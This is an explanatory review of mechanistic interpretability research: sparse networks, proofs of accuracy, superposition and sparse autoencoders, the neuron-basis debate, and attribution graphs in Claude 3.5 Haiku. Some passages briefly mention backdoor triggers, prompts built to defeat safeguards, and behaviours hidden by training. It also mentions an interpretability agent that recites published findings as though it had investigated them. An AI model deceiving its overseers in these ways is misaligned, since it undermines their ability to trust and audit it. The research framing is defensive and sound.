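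Even individual weights in such networks seem to make sense. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the surviving weights, far more than in an ordinary network. But the circuits are not fully separate from the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to it, of which the circuit uses only nine.

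In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A bigger network can partly make up for this, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They also trained a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one layer by layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change back to the ordinary model, the ordinary model's prediction shifted in the expected direction. This method might eventually help to explain existing models, but so far the researchers have tried it on only two small tasks.

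### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Ablation scores depend on the researcher's choices, such as what replaces a removed part. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is, a test that leaves less room for choice.

Gross and colleagues studied networks that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs would prove a network's accuracy without any knowledge of its mechanism, but that proof is extremely long. The researchers found that the networks attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to. Knowing this lets a proof treat many inputs together. For example, if a network is correct on certain inputs with at most three different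 numbers, it must also be correct on the more varied inputs built from them.

The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Whatever the explanation leaves out, the proof must assume the worst about, so gaps in the explanation lower the accuracy that it can guarantee. These are averages over 151 networks:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
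|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some quantities barely vary | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

A perfect explanation would give a short proof with no loss of accuracy. The actual explanation was incomplete, so the shorter proofs, which relied more on understanding the network, guaranteed less. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same number of operations, but the one that uses one more fact about the network guarantees twice as much. When Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to different networks, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the description of attention more closely, though the relationship was loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025)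 notes that the test works for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

The method has trouble with small differences between each part of a network and its description. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Over several steps the worst-case error grows until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, which would make proofs about large networks very hard.

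An estimate of a network's accuracy does not have to assume the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, with a challenge to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as one could measure it by trying random inputs. For a network with 10 weights that picks the smaller of two numbers, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

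ARC has not yet fully explained a network with only 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do and used the idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other eleven neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to parts of the handmade network. In Craver's terms, the handmade network is only a how-possibly model of the trained one. Researchers have recovered the mechanism of the modular addition network, which has about 500 times as many weights, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, though ARC's standard is also much stricter than an ablation test.

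### What each explanation cost

| Network | Weights | What the explanation covers | Human work reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 227,000 | all 12,769 sums | "significant amounts of manual effort" |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | one kind of sentence, in 15 templates | no total; the team skipped some checks for lack of time |
| Weight-sparse transformers | up to tens of millions nonzero | three of 20 small coding tasks | about one researcher-day per task |
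| Largest of four numbers | 8,300 | all 16.8 million inputs | no total; 102 kinds of proof |

The researcher-day figure is the most encouraging, but it leaves out the work of inventing the method and training the models. Gao and colleagues also picked the three tasks because their circuits looked simple. The GPT-2 circuit covers only one kind of sentence, a tiny part of what the model can do, and explaining the rest one behaviour at a time would take more work than people could do.

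In 2026 software took over more of this work. Earlier tools mostly found the important components and left people to work out what they did. *S^3martCirc* (2026) alternates between the two jobs, so that a guess about what one component does can guide the search for others, and it recovered circuits that people had already explained. Language-model agents can now propose explanations too, but it is hard to tell how good those explanations are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that agreement with human explanations can be misleading. An agent that has read about a famous circuit can describe it without investigating anything. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 described the GPT-2 circuit fairly well and listed specific heads, but it called them the "canonical heads" from published work, which it wrongly credited to Anthropic.

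A fairer test would use networks that nobody has explained. ARC's collection suits this well because anyone can check an estimate of a network's accuracy without knowing the right explanation. Training with a new random seed also produces a network that no agent has read about.

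## What the meaningful parts of a large language model are

To explain a mechanism, researchers first have to divide the system into parts. In the modular addition network, the useful parts were five frequencies, each spread over many neurons. Individual neurons are the obvious parts of a large language model, but by 2023 much of the field had stopped using them because a typical neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, argued that abandoning neurons had been a mistake.

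### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The most famous of these neurons was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar neuron in a small language model, which was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make poor parts for an explanation because someone who knows that the neuron is active still can't tell which of its topics is present, and switching it off affects how the network handles all of them.

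Early surveys suggested that most neurons were like this. Cammarata recalls two surveys from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In a study by Bricken and colleagues, which Anthropic published, a person rated how well they could explain each neuron, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

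The results also depended on the network's design. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier work at the company, changing the function that each neuron applies to its input raised the share of neurons with a quick, clear explanation from 35% to 60%. The model performed as well as before, though the change may have made other features harder to find. The 1.7% and 60% figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and different tests of what counts as interpretable.

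### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can give each feature its own combination of activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
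| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these are three arrows at 120° to one another. A later neuron can check for a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. If only a cat is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the sums are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others. Many neurons turn negative sums into zero, which leaves exactly the right answer of 1 for cat and 0 for the others.

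If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The checks give 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and −1 for tree, so the network identifies the right pair but at half strength. If all three appear, the activations cancel out. The scheme therefore works only when few features are present at once. That is usually true of text, since most passages have nothing to do with most topics.

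Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains experiments in which small networks packed five features into two neurons, and others in which 400 features shared 30 neurons. With five features in two neurons, each feature has its own direction, and neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, so a later neuron must not respond to any signal weaker than that. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, and the layer could hold many thousands of such directions with little interference between any two.

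*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, with activations of 0.71 and 0.71 for cat, and 0.71 and −0.71 for car. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and a later layer can separate the two features perfectly. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to show that a network uses superposition.

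### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to recover their directions. One option, suggested in a paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is to train models whose features don't overlap. The other is to train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features in an existing model's activity.

Let x be the list of activations in one layer for one token. The autoencoder computes

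f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in the model's activity. The list f is usually several times longer than x, but most of its entries should be zero for any given token. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over many tokens. This is nearly the objective that Olshausen and Field used on photographs, with one term for reconstruction error and one that penalizes activity. Their program searched for the best activities for each image, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one step. Each column of W₂ has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making f tiny and W₂ huge.

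As in sparse coding, the penalty favours directions that recur in the data. Suppose two neurons often have activations of 0.6 and 0.8 together. An autoencoder with one feature per neuron needs strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. An autoencoder with a single feature for the combination needs a strength of only 1 for the same reconstruction, so training favours the single feature. But the penalty also makes the strengths too low. If a feature's true strength is 1, the loss at strength f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength comes out as 0.9. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

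Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated both without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Other researchers soon applied the method to larger models. Goodfire also built on it and explained the technique in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital credited Goodfire with breakthrough results in resolving superposition this way.

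The features are less reliable than these results suggest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with the same data but different random seeds. Each had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared between seeds. Some variation is harmless, as when one autoencoder has a single feature for legal language and another has separate ones for contracts and statutes. But if the features were simply the model's own parts, two runs should agree far more often. The older design with the penalty was more consistent than the newer one that keeps a fixed number of features.

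Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of what a network has learned. Claflin notes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders can also reconstruct a model's activity closely and still leave features that mix several meanings.

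In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the method had also disappointed in practice. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a linear probe (one weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples) did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features. The gap was clearest on kinds of prompt absent from the probe's training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, as part of a wider change of aims at the leading laboratories. The result does not refute superposition, since a probe has the advantage of being trained for the task. But if the model represents harmful intent, a good dictionary of its features ought to make it easy to find.

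### The argument that networks are already clean

Some researchers had kept working with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit made of neurons could be as small as one made of autoencoder features. They estimated each neuron's contribution from how much a slight change in its activation would change the output. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. In another circuit, small groups of neurons handled the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital.

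Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view while at OpenAI, made a much broader claim in an October 2026 essay, arguing that the field had misread its best evidence. The neuron for cats and cars, for example, responded to a V shape that both share. In another standard example, a circuit that Cammarata and a colleague found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. They took this for superposition, with the network storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

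The essay's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added architectural improvements that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, each neuron in the smaller networks should have represented more unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

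This is good evidence that one famous network was hard to read because of its design, and it agrees with the earlier finding that a different function makes more neurons readable. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does. For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on looking at what neurons respond to.

He thinks most of the remaining polysemantic neurons got that way through a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

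### Where the 90% figure comes from

In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are different weighted sums of the same inputs and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The number g acts as a gate. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is 2.86, and the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, SiLU(g) is only −0.14, so the neuron does very little whatever u is. The neuron then adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers w, to the token's own list. A strong negative activation therefore adds the opposite of what a positive one adds, and Cammarata counts the two signs of each neuron as separate "poles".

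He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary, and says the number depends on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were small.

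The tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the software examined only the text before each activation. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. Corrections like this are legitimate, but a researcher who expects a common theme and keeps looking can often find one. Only a test that could fail will distinguish a real theme from an invented one.

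The essay also attracted a lot of attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in people believing that large models are readable. But the essay argues against sparse autoencoders, a method the company had previously promoted.

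A news summary by newsroomamerica.com (2026) collects other researchers' reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right because they measure different things. Someone could label nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

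### Testing the descriptions

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons in each layer. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

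Small changes in loss can matter, although Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest. At Chinchilla's scale, training cannot remove 92% of the loss, so a 2.9% rise in the total would increase the removable part by more than a third. Training the model with a sixth of the compute would be expected to cause about the same increase. The comparison is rough, because the proportions may differ for Qwen. The average rise can also be small even if the weak activations matter a great deal for rare tokens.

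To find out what each neuron does, the team then traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" by those connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) emphasizes such cases more, and uses several AI agents to sort the texts that activate a neuron into groups, each with its own description. Both methods allow a neuron to have one function or several, so the two research teams differ mainly in how often they expect several.

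Grouping by function is sensible for explaining a mechanism, but it differs from the approach of the 2023 surveys, which examined whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. Tigges and colleagues test whether the neuron does the same thing in each text, so a neuron could pass their test even if the texts that activate it look different.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In one, a language model read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy when a neuron responds to a specific topic. Anyone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can guess that it won't fire for a random recipe, but would find it harder to predict whether it fires for a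 passage about Utah.

The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers switched a neuron off in passages where it was strongly active, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced its activations, token by token, with values that a language model had guessed from the description. This recovered 73% of the loss that could be recovered. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that could be recovered, the simulation would recover about 0.06. A vague description could not do this, because the guesses have to get the strength and timing of each activation roughly right. In the last test, a language model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

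These are much better tests than asking people whether a description sounds right, since each could have failed. They apply mainly to strong activations, though, where neurons also have most of their influence. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what kinds of text Goodfire used and suggests several harder ones, including nonsense, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. That standard matters because people want interpretability most when a model does something they did not expect.

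### What neurons add to the output

Another defence of neurons came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes as well as what activates it. They read a neuron's contribution with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens calculates how small changes in a layer affect what comes later, averages these effects over many positions in text, and uses the average to translate the layer's activity into words (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

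One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both when the topic is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention any link between these seemingly unrelated topics. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

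Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. The finding also helps explain how a model could know more facts than it has neurons, even if every neuron had one job. It could use the same neurons in different combinations. In a small example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A hundred neurons would give 4,950 such pairs. No neuron in that example means anything alone, though, and Cammarata concedes that nobody yet knows how much combinations matter.

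In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same weakness in autoencoder features. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Neurons need no separate training, so they also avoid the problem of a dictionary that changes with the random seed.

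Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in its ordinary layers but only 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, or 112 neurons per number, so the neurons' outputs must overlap there even if each neuron has only one function. Linsefors argues that if the neurons also overlapped, there would be too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. If that is right, part of the dispute arises because people use "superposition" for both overlap among neurons and overlap in the residual stream.

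### Too many readable parts

Even if every neuron has a clear description, a person still has to follow the ones that matter for a given answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many that is in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found the smallest share of neurons the model could keep on each token without raising loss by more than 2.9%, the increase in Goodfire's paper.

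In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's view that neurons are selective. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened in every family of dense models, which are those without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
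|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues left one expert unchanged because it is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Choosing the strongest neurons from all the active ones reduced this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run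 this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

These results don't show whether each neuron has one job, so they don't contradict the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai promised a separate labelling study to test that, but had not published it by early December 2026.

A model can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are readable. At ten seconds per description, reading about 286,000 neurons for a single token would take roughly 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The reader would then know what each neuron responds to but not how the neurons affect one another. In the scheme of Machamer, Darden and Craver, the reader would have a long list of entities but lack most of the activities that connect them.

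Explaining one simple behaviour doesn't require all of a model's neurons, because most of them are doing something else at the time. The hundred neurons that match verbs to subjects are few enough to study one by one. Explaining more complex behaviour would probably require larger units, each standing for many neurons that do one job together. In the modular addition network, for example, "add the two angles" stands for hundreds of neurons. The network's periodic activity revealed that unit, but nobody has a general way to find such units in a large language model.

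## Following a computation through a large language model

A researcher can try to explain how a large language model reached one answer by following only the parts of its computation that mattered. Anthropic's interpretability team developed a method for doing this, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method on an 18-layer language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

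### Building an attribution graph

The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to replace the model's neurons with features that are easier to read. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neurons' output from their input instead of reproducing a layer's activity, so it can stand in for the neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, only a small share of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

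Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons on the chosen prompt, the researchers add a correction, called an error node, equal to the difference. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size gives some idea of how much the features leave out. The researchers leave the attention operations as they are. They record how much information moved to each token from each earlier token when the original model processed the prompt, and they hold those amounts fixed.

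With attention fixed, the influences on a feature add together, so researchers can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed. Suppose a feature for Dallas has a strength of 2, and each unit of strength adds 0.6 to the input of a feature for Texas. The Dallas feature then contributes 1.2. If the total input to the Texas feature is 1.5, the Dallas feature supplies 80% of it. In the graph, each active feature is a node and each contribution is an arrow. The arrows lead from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

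The complete graph is too big to read, so the researchers delete the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. They then group, by hand, features with related meanings and similar roles. They describe the resulting diagrams as subjective simplifications.

The graph describes the replacement model, so even a perfect graph is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed or strengthened one group of features in Claude itself and checked whether the other groups and the output changed as the graph predicted. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

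### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first and then the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas drive features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" drive others that promote naming a capital city. The two paths meet at features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the model uses the route through Texas and the shortcut at the same time.

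When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route. If the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, changing the state partway through the computation should not have produced the capital of a state the prompt never mentions. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

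Some of the other agreement between graph and model is automatic. The intervention method fixes the features' activity up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must match the graph's direct predictions. Later effects can differ, either because the graph omits another mechanism or because the original model lacks the chain of steps found in the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the original model's output.

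The method can also reveal unexpected mechanisms. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, which was a plausible guess because a language model's training objective concerns one token at a time. They found planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder missed them or the model did not plan.

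Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. A quarter is a good result for a commercial model, considering that it took a whole team to find the circuit for Mary and John in the much smaller GPT-2. But the researchers judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and they call their examples a biased sample.

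### Why the graphs do not add up to a whole model

An attribution graph applies to only one prompt. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" requires a new graph, with new attention patterns and new error nodes. Those two graphs had the same shape, but the first graph alone doesn't show which other prompts would produce that shape. In the task with Mary and John, researchers have found that circuits traced from individual prompts fall into several families, even though the task is the same in every prompt.

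Each graph also takes the attention pattern as given. It shows what the model did with the information from "Dallas", but not why attention moved that information to the end of the sentence. The account is therefore incomplete by the standard of Machamer, Darden and Craver, because some of its arrows stand for steps that nobody has explained.

The connections between features are the same for every prompt, so it might seem better to study them directly than to trace individual prompts. Features affect one another through the residual stream, which all the layers share. An earlier feature adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream, and a later feature multiplies the stream by another fixed list, entry by entry, and sums the results. Multiplying and summing the two lists in the same way gives a virtual weight, which measures how strongly the first feature directly affects the second whenever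 the first is active.

But the residual stream has far fewer numbers than there are features, so the lists overlap, and some virtual weights are accidents. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the model scores three possible next tokens from them:

| Next token | Its list | Score when the stream is (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 0) | 1 |
| T | (0, 1) | 1 |
| utions | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.42 |

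The letters "IN" in capitals often come before "E" or "T", so training makes the model add (1, 1) to the stream after "IN". This raises the scores for "E" and "T", but it raises the score for "utions" even more. The connection to "utions" is the strongest of the three, although it reflects no pattern in the data. Anthropic's researchers call such connections interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote that avoiding them was the team's main reason for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt, researchers can ignore every connection from an inactive feature.

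### An experiment with one layer

The example of "IN" and "utions" comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, in which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer with one layer, about 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The network has more than a hundred times as many virtual weights as parameters.

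The training text includes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, and after "ACETYLCHOLIN" the network correctly predicts "E". But the strongest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The network still predicts "E" because it adds the scores from three paths. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the path through attention to "ely", and the path through the neurons to "ATION". None of them ranks "E" first, but "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly high.

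Turner and colleagues measured a virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the network's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", because other paths nearly always overrode it, and the small effect it had was harmful. Across the network, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a researcher who reads only the largest ones will miss some important connections and spend time on others that do nothing useful. The most effective weights, however, were nearly all helpful.

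The team then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective:

| Share kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing nearly half of the connections did almost no harm, which confirms that many of them are irrelevant. But 50 million is still 17 times the number of parameters in the original network, and keeping only 1% of the connections badly damaged its predictions. A better way of choosing which to remove would probably not help much, because in a random sample of virtual weights, 47.6% reduced the loss on average, if only slightly. Even preserving only 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is still nearly three times the original number of parameters.

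Turner and colleagues suspect that they described the network in terms of the wrong parts. A connection from one group of tokens to another, such as from word endings to word beginnings, could replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. The networks that learned modular multiplication also looked complicated until researchers relabelled the numbers. But nobody has found the right relabelling for even this tiny language model, and the team's most accurate measurements require too much computation to use on large ones.

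### Inputs without end

Even if researchers could explain how a model responds to any given prompt, they would still have to choose which prompts to examine, because there are too many to cover. The explanation of the modular addition network covers every input that network can receive, but a language model with Open-1B's vocabulary has about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of only ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but the others include requests that nobody has yet thought of making. When a model works as an agent, its inputs also include its own earlier outputs and whatever its tools return. Researchers could keep explaining more behaviours and never examine a prompt containing the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

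This is a strong argument against building up an explanation one behaviour at a time, but a weaker one against mechanism-level explanation in general, because one mechanism can cover unlimited inputs. For example, we can explain an adding machine without listing every sum. If language models mostly reuse a moderate number of general procedures, researchers could describe those procedures instead of the behaviours. But they would also have to show that no other part of the model interferes, which again requires knowing something about every part. Each small region of inputs may also have its own explanation, with none of these explanations holding for all inputs.

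### Reading a model's activity as words

Some newer tools describe what a model represents at a given moment but leave out the connections. One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 and which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons contribute. The lens expresses effects as slopes, arranges them in a table called a Jacobian, and averages these tables into a single table J for each layer. Multiplying J by the layer's current activity h gives Jh, which indicates the words that this activity tends to promote later.

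Suppose one number in h affects the score for "Texas" with a slope of 3 in one passage and 1 in another. The average slope is 2, so when the number in h is 1.5, it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the lens's score for "Texas". If a third passage has a slope of 50, the average rises to 18 and the lens's reading becomes misleading.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that noisy positions do corrupt the average in this way. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts a layer's activity into clusters and calculates a separate table for each. It then combines these tables, so there is still one per layer. The weights for combining them are learned, and their main effect is to discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also calculates slopes with a more reliable method that other researchers had proposed, and filters out words that appear for no good reason.

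Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested the J++ lens by checking whether it could find the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In the Dallas example, that step is Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J++ lens found such steps more reliably than the original lens did, though they present the work as preliminary. Tests like this require knowing what the step should be, so they can't establish how often the lens misses a step that nobody anticipated.

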